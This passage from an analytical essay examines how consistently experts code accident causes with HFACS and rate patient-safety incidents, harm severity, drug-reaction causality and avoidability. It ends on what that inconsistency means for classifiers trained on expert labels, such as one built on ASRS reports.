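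O'Connor also compared the aviators with a reference list. Two psychologists who knew the scheme and had investigated accidents in several industries coded both accidents and settled their differences by consensus. They chose 21 nanocodes for the aeroplane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. O'Connor tested whether the share of aviators who chose each of these codes was significantly above the 50% expected by chance. It was for only 6 of the 21 aeroplane codes and 9 of the 26 helicopter codes. Six may be too many, because two of those codes are missing from O'Connor's own list of the seven that at least half of the aviators chose. Significantly more than half of the aviators left out another 8 of the aeroplane codes and 9 of the helicopter codes. One of these was fatigue in the helicopter accident, which only a third of the aviators recorded.

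Half is a demanding standard when people choose about one code in nine. By the same kind of estimate, about 13 of the average aviator's 17 codes for the helicopter accident were on the psychologists' list. The aviators named far fewer causes than the psychologists, but the psychologists accepted most of the causes the aviators named. The comparison cannot settle who was right about fatigue, because the reference list is the agreed opinion of two people.

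O'Connor thinks the main problem is overlapping definitions, and gives overconfidence and complacency as an example. The scheme's definition of complacency mentions "an attitude of overconfidence". Yet these two were among the codes the aviators agreed on most. For the helicopter accident, 86.2% chose overconfidence and 80.0% chose complacency, so many must have chosen both. Better evidence of overlap is that where most aviators chose one code in a category, they tended to be more divided over the other codes in it. O'Connor recommends more training and believes the services could drop or merge at least a third of the nanocodes.

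### Interviews and mishap boards

A written summary may omit the fact that would decide between two codes. To get closer to an investigation, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 military officers code an aviation incident from an interview with someone involved in it. Mean kappa was high, at 0.75, but at least half of the officers agreed that a code was causal for only 22.5% of the selected codes. The corresponding figure for codes that did not apply was 84.4%.

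The coefficient of 0.75 may be so high because of the way it corrects for chance. O'Connor and colleagues call it Fleiss' kappa, but Ergai, who reviewed earlier tests of HFACS, describes it as "multi-rater kappa free". That variant sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question this is 50%, the same baseline as in r_wg, so every code that nobody would have considered raises the average. If Ergai is right, 0.75 mainly reflects how many of the 147 codes were irrelevant to the incident.

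The board that investigates a naval squadron's accident has at least five members, including a flight surgeon and officers who know how the aircraft is maintained and operated. In *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, O'Connor and Walker (2011) therefore divided 204 students training as safety officers into 30 simulated boards of about seven people. Each board received the evidence from one of two military accidents and coded its causes.

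The boards agreed more often on which codes did not apply than on which did. Agreement was at least 50% for 91.0% of the codes that did not apply, but for only 14.6% of the selected codes. Of all the nanocodes, 56.9% reached an acceptable level of reliability.

This experiment cannot measure the effect of group work exactly, because nobody coded the same evidence alone. The 14.6% is also hard to compare with the 22.5% from the interview study, which used another incident and a different number of raters. Still, the result suggests that discussion alone will not produce reproducible codes. Although discussion can correct a member's slip, it cannot make separate boards settle a disputed cause in the same way. Adjudicated gold labels have the same problem. A dataset usually contains the decisions of one panel, and a developer cannot infer from its members' agreement after discussion what a second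 panel would have decided.

O'Connor and Walker suggest simplifying the scheme and involving a human factors or organisational psychologist. If such specialists share an understanding of the categories, they should agree on codes more often than operational staff do.

### Controllers and human factors specialists

Olsen compared the two kinds of expertise in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), a study of Australian military air traffic control. According to Ergai, the participants were four air traffic controllers and three human factors specialists. They all taught themselves HFACS from the same workbook, which contained definitions, examples and a solved exercise. They then coded the findings in 14 incident reports.

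| Group | Same level of HFACS | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| Four air traffic controllers | 64.8% | 36.1% |
| Three human factors specialists | 56.4% | 34.5% |

The specialists agreed with each other slightly less often than the controllers did. The groups were too small for this difference to mean much, and a larger study might reverse it. Still, the specialists' training evidently did not give them a common way of applying the categories.

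The low agreement, about 35%, is more surprising because neither of the usual explanations for O'Connor's results can account for it. Participants used ordinary HFACS categories, so they did not have to choose among 147 nanocodes, and Olsen had marked the findings in advance, so they did not have to search the reports for causes. Olsen considers several other explanations, including the HFACS model itself and how organisations write incident reports, and doubts that HFACS coding is reliable in small organisations.

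Ergai also describes an earlier experiment by Olsen and Shorrock (2010) that used the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS. Eleven controllers with varying experience of the scheme coded two incident reports. They agreed on 39.9% of categories and 19.8% of the finer codes. Four people coded five reports a second time, at least four months after the first. They repeated their own categories between 36% and 46% of the time, hardly better than the agreement between different controllers. When people are that inconsistent, comparing annotators cannot show much about their opinions, because each might answer differently next time.

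### Ninety-five causes, sorted twice

Ergai's own study, a doctoral thesis from 2013, gave much better results. The 125 participants were safety professionals from various industries whose employers were considering HFACS. They had just completed a two-day course run by HFACS Inc. Each then assigned 95 short statements to HFACS categories, one category per statement. Ergai had taken the statements from real accident reports in transport, mining, hotels and other sectors, choosing five for each of the 19 categories. Two weeks later, 59 of the participants sorted the same statements again at home or at work.

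| | Same level | Same category | Kappa, levels | Kappa, categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, two weeks apart (average of 59) | 90.2% | 78.5% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Two people, first session (125) | 84.8% | 68.7% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Two people, second session (59) | 85.3% | 68.1% | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Kappa is close to percent agreement for the categories because Ergai included the same number of statements for each one, so little agreement is expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha between people was also 0.67 in the first session, just above the minimum that Krippendorff accepts for tentative conclusions.

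One participant repeated 99% of their category codes after two weeks, while another repeated only 57%. On average, people changed about 22% of their own codes, and two different people disagreed on about 31%. If participants all understood the categories the same way and differed only through inconsistency, these two figures would be the same. This suggests that about two-thirds of the disagreement between people comes from individual inconsistency and the rest from lasting differences in how they understand the categories. The true inconsistency may be higher, since some people probably remembered their first answers. A project that can afford only one annotator could therefore still learn something about its labels by having that person code a sample twice.

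The averages also hide large differences between categories. The table below gives Krippendorff's alpha for the five categories where people agreed with each other least and the three where they agreed most.

| Category | One person, two weeks apart | Different people, first session |
|---|---|---|
| Decision error | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Planned inappropriate operations | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Inadequate supervision | 0.66 | 0.51 |
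| Supervisory violation | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Skill-based error | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Organizational climate | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Failed to correct a known problem | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Physical environment | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The first five are the categories in which even individuals' agreement with themselves fell below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. Ergai's summary mentions only these five, for both kinds of agreement, but agreement between different people in the first session was below the minimum in nine of the 19 categories. The other four were resource management, exceptional violation, adverse physiological state and technological environment.

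Unfortunately, this list includes skill-based error and decision error. According to Ergai's review, skill-based errors are the most common unsafe act in most industries, and decision errors often come second. The case for spending money on basic flying skills depends on telling the two apart. In Ergai's first session, 31% of participants classified one of the five decision-error statements as skill-based error.

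Ergai published the distribution of answers for every statement, which shows what the participants disagreed about. One statement describes a shift supervisor who was "mentally tired after working two shifts". Three-quarters of the participants coded this as an adverse mental state, 11% as an adverse physiological state and 6% as planned inappropriate operations. Ergai plausibly suggests that the 11% overlooked the word "mentally". The 6% may have read the sentence correctly but coded the decision to schedule two shifts in a row.

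A statement about a construction worker who smoked marijuana on the job divided participants further. Half coded it as an exceptional violation, and nearly a third coded it as either an adverse physiological state or an adverse mental state. Ergai regards the adverse state codes as mistakes because they describe the consequence of the act instead of the act itself. Coding the act is a sensible rule for using HFACS, and better training could teach it, but a person who breaks the rule may still understand what happened on the construction site.

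Three of the statements contained more than one cause. In one, a noise distracted an electrical operator, who then forgot to take some readings. Of the participants, 44% coded this as a skill-based error, 30% as the physical environment and 22% as an adverse mental state. As in the runway report, someone forgot a step and there were two possible explanations for it. Ergai had tried to remove such compound statements because people can disagree about them without misunderstanding anything. But leaving out all three raised agreement on categories only from 68.7% to 69.7%. Leaving out the five participants whose answers differed most from everyone else's instead raised it to 69.9%. A few bad questions or careless people were therefore not the main source of the disagreement.

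### Finding causes and sorting them

Before participants saw a statement, Ergai had read an accident report and decided what the cause was. The report on the loss of the fishing vessel *Katmai*, for example, describes winds of 60 to 70 knots, waves of 20 to 30 feet, severe weather predictions, the ship's exposed position and the master's decision to continue fishing. Participants read only that the captain "chose to continue fishing" despite the predictions and the exposed location. In that statement the weather is background, and the word "chose" suggests a decision error. Someone who had read the full report might also have coded the physical environment, or wondered what the owners expected of the captain.

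For the runway report, this preparation would remove the step on which the analysts disagreed, which was choosing the statements that belonged on the list of causes. Suppose a researcher extracted the statement "The crew did not arm the speedbrakes, an item on the landing checklist". Analysts A, B and C would probably all code it as a skill-based error. They might agree just as well on a second statement, that the captain had accepted a new runway without consulting the first officer, and on a third about tiredness. They would then have perfect agreement on the three statements, but their disagreement about causes would remain unresolved.

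Ergai presents the study as a test of coding alone, and cites an estimate by Ross, Wallace and Davies that agreement is about 10% lower when people work from actual reports. The effect could easily be larger. Suppose, for illustration, that a second analyst notices only 60% of the causes the first one listed, and that the two agree on the category of those causes as often as Ergai's participants did. The second analyst would then reproduce 0.60 × 0.687, or 41%, of the first analyst's codes.

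The extraction step cannot explain the gap between Ergai and Olsen, since both gave coders the causes in advance. Training is a likelier explanation, because one study used two days of classroom teaching and the other used a workbook. The statements probably mattered too, because Ergai tested them on ten graduate students before the main study and revised the ones that many of them miscoded or found ambiguous. An organisation's own incident reports are not edited this way. The 69% agreement came from people coding clear, separate causes straight after a good course, so staff who code reports as they arrive would probably agree less often.

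### The dispute over whether HFACS is reliable

The developers of HFACS have mostly relied on a different kind of experiment, in which a few trained analysts code many accidents. Ergai's review lists several. In the largest, five people classified more than 6,000 causal factors from 2,500 general aviation accidents, with an average kappa of 0.72. In a study by Li and Harris, an instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist coded 523 Taiwanese air force accidents, and kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.83. *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery*, a more recent paper by Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues, reports kappas of 0.635 and 0.642 for three trained analysts who coded observations from heart operations at two hospital systems.

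Such studies cover a wide range of accidents, an advantage over O'Connor's experiments, which used only one or two. But they show very little about how people differ, because analysts who learn a scheme together develop common habits for awkward cases. Their agreement is evidence that one team can code consistently, though another team with different habits could be just as consistent.

*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers with data on the reliability of HFACS, which Wiegmann and Shappell had developed. It found that most of the papers reported acceptable agreement, and that agreement was higher in studies with more training and larger samples.

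Burnham (2017), who worked at the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter to the journal that the review had misrepresented O'Connor's three studies by listing them as showing that the scheme was reliable. According to Burnham, O'Connor and colleagues had found acceptable agreement overall but not on the causes, and had attributed the good overall figure to codes that clearly did not apply. By Burnham's count, only six of the 14 papers had specifically tested agreement between raters, and five of those six had found the scheme unreliable. The sixth had used two raters. The only studies with more than ten raters were O'Connor's.

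The letter also reported that on 1 October 2015 the Air Force stopped coding the human factors in Class C and Class D ground mishaps, the two least severe of its four accident classes. Burnham gave the unreliability of DOD-HFACS as the reason.

Shappell replied in the same issue that O'Connor had tested nanocodes, and that nanocodes "are not HFACS". Organisations write their own nanocodes to suit their operations, whereas HFACS itself consists of the four levels and 19 categories. Shappell also argued that several unfavourable studies had given participants too little training, used too few accidents or made people identify causes before coding them. Shappell cited the 2016 journal version of Ergai's study, which Shappell and Wiegmann co-authored, as evidence that HFACS itself works. Shappell thought it "imprudent" to discard the whole framework when the services could have cut the number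 of nanocodes.

Burnham is right about O'Connor's results. The 2010 study reports an acceptable overall figure and poor agreement on causes in the same sentence, but the review's conclusion of "reliable" reflects only the overall figure. Anyone who uses accident codes to plan prevention needs to know the causes, and agreement among investigators about the dozens of codes that do not apply is of little help.

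Shappell is right that disagreement over nanocodes need not extend to the categories above them. Two aviators who chose a checklist error and a procedural error would disagree on two nanocodes but agree on skill-based error. O'Connor's 2008 tables group the nanocodes by category but give averages over nanocodes, so they do not show how often this happened. Regrouping the original answers by category would show it. For now, the best evidence on the categories comes from experiments without nanocodes, where agreement was about 35% in Olsen's study and 69% in Ergai's. Ergai's figure is respectable, but Shappell helped supervise the thesis it comes from, and HFACS Inc. had trained the participants. Researchers with no connection to the scheme should repeat the experiment.

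Their disagreement over the two-step task is partly about what HFACS is for. Shappell's reply describes it as a tool for grouping causes that investigators have already identified, and Wiegmann and colleagues used it this way, limiting their coders to causes named by federal investigators. Ergai's experiment is a fair test of that use. O'Connor's experiments are closer to the work of a military accident board, which must also find the causes. They are also a better guide to coding voluntary reports such as those in ASRS, because a pilot's narrative comes without a list of causes and the analyst must both identify and classify them.

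The armed services kept the scheme and revised it. Naval Safety Command's *Policy on the Collection and Analysis of Mishap Human Factors Data* contains version 8.0, which a joint working group approved in May 2022. It requires investigators to establish all the causes of an accident and how they are related before looking at any codes. They must then write a statement connecting each code they select to the evidence. If they find this difficult, the code probably does not apply. Under the policy, investigators should also analyse near misses and minor accidents as rigorously as severe ones, which is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's decision in 2015.

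These instructions address some of the problems in the experiments. Separating the search for causes from the choice of codes lets a board notice which of the two it is arguing about, and a written justification gives later readers something to check. A more doubtful instruction is that investigators should "be willing to deselect codes that are contentious" and concentrate on those that best support the identified causes and require corrective action. This will save time in meetings and may well improve agreement between boards. But a cause on which a board was evenly divided can then disappear from the database, and later readers cannot tell it from a cause that nobody considered.

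Some codes may be in reports mainly because the software requires them. In *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0*, an article for Air Force personnel, Sluss writes that investigators needed "creative interpretation" to apply the previous version outside aviation. Sluss adds that the Air Force's reporting system will not accept most final reports without an HFACS code, so an investigator who thinks no code fits usually still has to enter one.

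## Agreement studies in patient safety and drug safety

The HFACS experiments were mostly about causes. In hospitals and drug safety, experts also code what happened to the patient and how much harm it did, and researchers have measured agreement on each of these questions. Experts usually agree well about what happened and less well about severity. On causes and avoidability, agreement ranges from good to little better than chance. None of the studies asked the same people all of these questions about the same reports, so some of the differences may come from the people, scales and cases.

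### What happened

Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, analysed 300 investigations of serious incidents from 56 Australian health services. They used the World Health Organization's classification to code the main type of each incident, such as falls, medication or clinical process. Two researchers coded 20 reports together and then another 40 separately. On those 40, Cohen's kappa was 0.95 for the main type and 0.82 one level down, where the coder decides, for example, whether a clinical process failed at diagnosis or treatment. If the 40 reports had the same mix of types as the full set, a kappa of 0.95 means the researchers disagreed on only one or two of them.

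This task was easier than coding with HFACS. The reports averaged 21.5 pages and came from investigators who had finished their inquiries, and a coder can recognise a fall without knowing why the patient fell.

The study's main question, whether investigators look beyond individual staff to the wider health system, was harder to answer. To answer it, Bowditch and colleagues also coded the contributing factors that the investigators had named. Five researchers divided the reports between them, so only one person coded each report. They used a common codebook and met weekly to settle unclear cases, but did not measure their agreement. They discussed, for example, how to tell an organisation's policies from local protocols. Their framework puts policies under "organisation" and local protocols under "tools and technology", so researchers who distinguished them differently would have assigned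 the same factor to different levels of the system. The study's main finding, that 47% of the factors concerned people, depends on these codes, and the kappa of 0.95 is not evidence that they are reliable.

De Feijter and colleagues used the same WHO scheme in a Dutch hospital and got a kappa of 0.73. They calculated it from only the first code on each report, because Cohen's kappa allows one category per item. But their results counted all 1,282 codes given to the 1,015 reports, and about a fifth of these were second or third codes that the kappa did not cover. Krippendorff's alpha with the MASI distance could have included them.

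*Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) compared patients' complaints with staff reports of the same events at a large London hospital, and also found lower agreement at the finer level. For complaints, Gwet's AC1 was 0.69 when two researchers chose among three broad domains (clinical, management and relationship) and 0.55 when they chose a more specific problem category, such as communication or listening. For staff reports, AC1 was 0.78 for the domain. Complaints may be harder to code because patients often describe several connected problems over a long period, while staff usually report one event. These AC1 values are not directly comparable with the kappas from Australia.

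### When one person codes most of the reports

All three teams used a common, labour-saving design. Two people practise on some reports together, independently code a sample of perhaps 10% to 20%, and calculate a kappa. If the kappa is high enough, one of them codes the rest alone. Bowditch and colleagues double-coded 13% of their reports for incident type, and the other two teams about a tenth.

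The double-coded sample is a good check for vague definitions, but researchers cannot tell from the kappa which of the remaining labels a second person would have changed. If two researchers disagree on 8 of 40 double-coded reports, they would probably also disagree on about 48 of another 240.

Small samples also contain few examples of rare categories. Of the 300 Australian incidents, ten were healthcare-associated infections and one concerned nutrition. A random sample of 40 would include one or two of the infections and probably not the nutrition incident. The overall kappa would be high even if the two researchers disagreed widely about what belongs in these categories.

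The timing of the sample also matters. The Australian pair double-coded their 40 reports near the start, soon after agreeing on 20 others. If the coder who continued alone changed habits over the next 240 reports, the kappa would not reflect it. De Feijter and colleagues drew their sample at random, so their kappa is more likely to reflect such a change.

Finally, the second coder is usually a close colleague who helped decide how to apply the scheme, so the kappa has the same weakness as those from small HFACS teams. A classifier trained and tested on such a dataset mostly learns to reproduce one person's coding. It would take little more work to give the sample to someone outside the project, spread it over the whole coding period and add extra reports from the rare categories.

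### How severe the harm was

Hospitals use severity codes to decide which incidents to investigate, so a wrong code can leave a serious event uninvestigated. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020) gave nine written scenarios to 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals. The nurses rated each on a seven-level scale, from two kinds of near miss up to a "sentinel event", defined as an error that may have contributed to or caused the patient's death. The table shows how many nurses chose each level for four of the scenarios, with the two kinds of near miss combined.

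| Scenario | Near miss | No harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Sentinel event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on the wrong site | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 72 | 203 |
| Mislabelled specimen | 3 | 2 | 2 | 110 | 66 | 103 |
| Allergy to contrast agent | 5 | 8 | 17 | 131 | 115 | 9 |
| Medication at the wrong time | 64 | 91 | 107 | 18 | 6 | 1 |

Overall kappa was 0.21. Based on the published counts, two nurses picked at random would choose the same level for a scenario 36% of the time on average. For the mislabelled specimen, they would agree 33% of the time, and in 28% of pairs one nurse would call it moderate harm and the other a sentinel event.

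The definitions may partly explain this split. Those for moderate harm, severe harm and sentinel events all include errors that "may have contributed to" the harm. A wrong label on a specimen causes harm later, when a doctor treats the wrong patient or misses a disease. A nurse who rates the harm so far will choose a different level from a nurse who rates the harm the error could cause, even if they agree on the facts of the scenario.

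Lee and colleagues mainly blame a lack of training. Nearly all the nurses (98.6%) had received some safety training, but only 63% said it had covered the grades and criteria for reporting incidents. The researchers cite two similar American studies with kappas of 0.45 and 0.48. In one of them, *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*, Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and colleagues had nurses at a cancer centre score ten scenarios and also found the scores inconsistent. The American studies used a different scale with fewer levels, which may explain part of the difference in kappa.

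More specific definitions seem to improve agreement. *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale* reports an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for ordered or numerical ratings) of 0.69 among clinicians who graded adverse events in newborns. The correlation was 0.80 for events that had their own severity criteria in the scale.

A panel of experts can agree with each other but not with the codes already in the database. Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen (2026), in *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, selected 47 errors from Finnish intensive care units involving potassium, which can be fatal if given too fast or in too strong a solution. Head nurses had originally classified the harm. Seven specialists in intensive care or medication safety rated the errors again and reached consensus on 42, but their rating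 matched the original on only 25, with a kappa of 0.34.

The figures of 42 and 25 are not quite comparable, because the researchers merged minor and moderate harm for the consensus count but kept them separate for the comparison with the head nurses. They also counted some cases as consensus when only four of the seven experts agreed. Merging the two harm levels in the comparison as well would raise the number of matches only to 27.

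Kurttila and colleagues conclude that potassium errors may be more serious than they appear in the database, and write that the panel rated most errors higher than the head nurses had. Their table of cases does not support this. The panel rated 13 errors higher and 6 lower, and the original harm was unknown for another 3. The head nurses had classified 8 of the 13 errors that the panel rated higher as harmless, and the researchers had selected such errors because the person reporting them had described consequences for the patient. Among the 26 errors that the head nurses had classified as harmful, the panel rated 5 higher and 6 lower. The ratings show disagreement, but no clear tendency among head nurses to understate harm.

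A coder's severity rating also depends on whose account the coder reads. Van Dael and colleagues found 446 events that both a patient and a member of staff had described, and the patient's account implied more harm in 60% of them. Patients described 78 events as causing major harm or death, and staff had reported 69% of these as near misses or as causing little or no harm. Staff usually write soon after the event, whereas patients write later, when they may know more about the consequences. Two coders could therefore apply the scale correctly and still record different levels of harm for the same event, if one read the patient's complaint and the other read the staff report.

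### Whether a drug caused the reaction

Drug safety specialists judge how likely it is that a particular drug caused a particular patient's symptoms, which is a narrower causal question than accident investigators face. They look at whether the timing fits, whether the symptoms improved when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether they came back when the patient took it again (a positive rechallenge). They also consider whether an illness or another drug could explain the symptoms.

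The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, relies on the expert to weigh this evidence. Four of its six categories express how likely the drug is to be the cause: certain, probable, possible and unlikely. The other two are for cases with missing information. "Conditional" is used temporarily while more data are due, and "unassessable" is used when nobody can judge the case. *Clinical characteristics and risk factors for cefaclor-induced immediate hypersensitivity* reprints the criteria. A reaction can be rated certain only if disease or other drugs cannot explain it, but it can be rated probable if they are unlikely to explain it. The criteria include no rule for deciding how unlikely these other explanations are.

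A decision tool replaces some of this judgement with fixed steps. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011) describe one in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*. They wanted an alternative to the Naranjo tool, a widely used questionnaire that scores each answer, because it had not worked well in their study of children in hospital. Many questions did not apply, and reactions that all the assessors considered definite, such as repeated fevers with a low white cell count during chemotherapy, scored too low to be classed as definite.

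The Liverpool tool is a flowchart. The assessor answers questions about timing, withdrawal of the drug, underlying disease, evidence for the mechanism and earlier reactions, and each answer determines the next question. The path ends at a rating of unlikely, possible, probable or definite. The same seven team members designed and tested the tool.

| Version and cases | Kappa, Liverpool | Kappa, Naranjo |
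|---|---|---|
| First prototype, 20 cases | 0.51 | |
| Second prototype, 10 children | 0.27 | |
| Second prototype, 10 adults | 0.13 | |
| Final version, 40 cases used in designing it | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Final version, 37 published cases | 0.43 | |
| Final version, 40 new cases | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The best result is in the last row, but those cases came from the team's own study of children. Gallagher and colleagues could not explain the improvement, though growing experience with the tool may have contributed. The 37 published cases better show how the tool performs on unfamiliar material, because they concerned adults and five of the seven assessors worked with children. One pair of assessors gave the same answer on 36 of these cases, while another pair agreed on only 57%. The researchers warn that developing the tool together may have led to "group-think".

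Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, tested the Liverpool tool with four experts in Cape Town who had not helped design it. The experts assessed 48 pairs of a suspected drug and an event from adult hospital admissions. For each pair, two randomly chosen experts used the Liverpool tool and the other two used WHO-UMC. No expert assessed the same case twice, so none could rely on an earlier answer.

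| | WHO-UMC | Liverpool |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 34 of 48 | 22 of 48 |
| Extreme disagreement | 3 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Kappa (95% confidence interval) | 0.61 (0.43 to 0.80) | 0.27 (0.07 to 0.46) |

An extreme disagreement is a difference of at least two levels, such as "definite" against "possible", or a case that only one expert considered unassessable. The experts did worse on both measures with the tool meant to standardise their judgement.

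Mouton and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to two questions in the flowchart that call for clinical judgement. One is how probable it is that an underlying disease caused the event. The two clinicians answered "low" 63% of the time and the two pharmacists 25%. The other is whether there is objective evidence of the mechanism. Only nine of 31 answers were "yes", and seven of those came from one pharmacist. An assessor who is unsure about underlying disease also never reaches the question about rechallenge, so a positive rechallenge, usually strong evidence that the drug caused the event, does not count. With WHO-UMC, two experts can disagree about the underlying disease and still reach the same category because of the other evidence.

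The comparison was not entirely fair to the Liverpool tool. All four experts already knew how to judge cases without a flowchart, and they had only a self-guided session on ten cases to learn the tool. They also came from one university department, where they may have developed similar habits.

*Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, a Brazilian study by Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), supports this caution. A hospital pharmacist and three final-year pharmacy students with 12 hours of training assessed 44 cases using ten methods. WHO-UMC tied for the highest kappa, at 0.36, and the Liverpool tool reached 0.29. Their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the study gives little reason to prefer either, and neither produced good agreement.

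The Naranjo tool has a similar history. According to Mouton and colleagues, its developers reported kappas of 0.69 to 0.86, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 for unaided judgement, but two later studies by other researchers found no such advantage. Anyone who plans to use a tool's codes as gold labels should therefore look for independent tests of it.

### Whether anyone could have avoided it

To call a reaction avoidable, an assessor has to consider both what happened and what better care would have looked like. Researchers also disagree on what counts as preventable. Nabhan, Elraiyah and colleagues (2012), in *What is preventable harm in healthcare?*, found seven kinds of definition in 127 publications. The most common required an identifiable cause that someone could have changed. Another treated harm as preventable if staff had not followed guidelines, and a few publications counted all harm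 as preventable. Kappas ranged from 0.23 to 0.95, and the reviewers found no evidence on whether any of the definitions was valid.

In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, Bracken, Nunn and colleagues (2017) chose guidelines as the standard for judging avoidability so that assessors would rely on sources a prescriber could look up, rather than on their own ideas of good practice. An assessor first identifies the best available plan for treating the patient and then decides whether staff followed it. If they did, the assessor rates the reaction as unavoidable.

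Six assessors, who were nurses, pharmacists and doctors, used the tool on 50 reactions in children. Kappa was 0.31 for the whole group and ranged from 0.12 to 0.75 for individual pairs. Agreement was low partly because the assessors had to find the guidelines themselves. Some did not look them up, and others quoted them from memory, sometimes incorrectly. Agreement was highest in oncology, where many treatments have detailed protocols. Supplying the relevant guideline with each case would be an obvious improvement, but it would not help where no guideline exists.

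Kappa was lower among the prison GPs in McFadzean and colleagues' study, but those GPs also had to find the harm, which was rare, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Bracken and colleagues also tested whether discussion helps. Nine people assessed 20 cases alone, and three groups, each with a nurse, a pharmacist and a doctor, assessed the same cases. Individuals matched the answers of a panel of senior investigators 54% of the time, and groups 47%. Three groups are too few to show that discussion makes judgements worse, but the result is some evidence against assuming that a consensus label is better than one person's label. In an earlier round, two multidisciplinary groups agreed with each other on only 13 of 20 cases. O'Connor and Walker's accident boards also disagreed with each other.

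### Accuracy and uniformity

Researchers who find low agreement usually recommend more training or clearer rules. Both can raise agreement considerably. In *Effect of standardized training*, inexperienced people judged whether medical trials had flaws that could bias their results. Pairs with standardised training had kappas between 0.93 and 1.00, compared with 0.00 to 0.38 for pairs with minimal training. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, three drug safety experts missed their target kappa of 0.50, discussed how to interpret the WHO-UMC criteria and then reached 0.64 on new cases.

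Higher agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. Annotators who come to agree more often may have learned to notice evidence they used to miss, or they may only have settled on the same answer to questions the evidence leaves open.

In *A pilot randomised controlled trial*, Conroy, Kirkham and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned about half of 35 trainee paediatricians to an online course. They then asked all 35 to classify 20 drug reactions with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart, and compared their answers with an expert panel's. The course group matched the panel's category on 9.2 cases on average and the others on 7.9. The difference of 1.3 could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 3.0). The trainees also reached some of the panel's categories by a different path through the flowchart. The best score for categories was 13 out of 20, but nobody reached the panel's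 category by the panel's path on more than 8. Some trainees said that the tool led them to an answer they did not believe. One would have called many of the reactions "possible" but kept arriving at "probable".

Even a clear improvement in this trial would have been hard to interpret, because a trainee whose judgements move closer to a panel's consensus may be learning to recognise drug reactions or to match the panel's preferences.

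In three of Mouton and colleagues' cases, experts using the same method agreed with each other, but the label depended on the method. The cases were blood in the urine of a patient on warfarin, liver injury in one on isoniazid and low blood sugar in one on insulin. In each, both experts who used WHO-UMC chose "definite", and both who used the Liverpool tool chose "probable". The Liverpool tool reserves "definite" for patients who have had the same reaction to the drug before or who react to it again. That convention is reasonable, but agreement that results from it is not evidence that "probable" is the right description of these cases.

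Gallagher and colleagues faced a similar choice when they designed the tool. With their first prototype, assessors chose "definite" for 85% of judgements, and kappa was 0.51. The team rejected it because the flowchart allowed "definite" without a rechallenge or an earlier reaction. With the second prototype, kappa fell to 0.27 and 0.13. The team was right to drop the version with the best agreement, since they had reason to think its answers were wrong.

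Shared information can have the same effect as a shared rule. Nabhan and colleagues point out that reviewers nearly always know the patient was harmed, and that this hindsight inflates their agreement about whether the harm was preventable. A warning sign that looked ambiguous on the ward can seem obvious to every reviewer who knows how the case ended.

Testing the experts' accuracy requires evidence they have not seen, which some drug cases could provide. When a patient took the suspected drug again, researchers could hide the result and ask experts how likely it was that the drug had caused the first reaction. They could then check whether the reactions rated probable came back more often than those rated unlikely, and repeat the test after training the experts. Positive rechallenges, in which the reaction returns, are uncommon in routine care, so a single hospital would probably have too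 few suitable cases, but a national database might have enough.

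## Classifiers trained on experts' codes

Disagreement among experts limits how high a classifier can score (the label ceiling), and inconsistent training labels can also make a code harder to learn. Classifiers often do well on the codes that people agree about. This may be because some codes are easier for both people and classifiers to recognise in a text, so the pattern doesn't show that disagreement holds classifiers back on the other codes.

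Early work was often optimistic. Morais et al. (2021), in *Identification of human errors and influencing factors*, trained a classifier on experts' human-factors codes and described its accuracy as comparable to the experts' own. That is reassuring only if experts agree with each other. In Olsen's study, air traffic controllers chose the same HFACS category about 36% of the time, so a classifier that performed only as well as they did would disagree with another controller on most findings.

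### Twelve human factors in pilots' reports

Boesser and Jentsch make the most direct comparison of people and a classifier in *Comparing Human and Machine Learning Classification of Human Factors in Incident Reports*, a paper for the 2021 International Symposium on Aviation Psychology. They took 17,253 ASRS reports that NASA's analysts had labelled with 12 human factors, and trained a fairly basic classifier to predict the labels from the narratives. Six people also labelled the same 400 reports. Three were active or former airline pilots with no formal schooling in human factors. The other three had a degree in human factors or a related subject, and either had flown commercially or knew airline operations.

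Agreement among the six annotators was low overall and varied widely between labels. Boesser and Jentsch plot Krippendorff's alpha for each label in a bar chart without printed values, but they name Fatigue, on which the classifier also performed best, as one of the labels with the most agreement. They describe a looser resemblance for the other labels, writing that human agreement and classifier performance "did not exactly correlate".

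| Label | Test reports with the label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 166 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Communication Breakdown | 1,267 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Situational Awareness | 2,017 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
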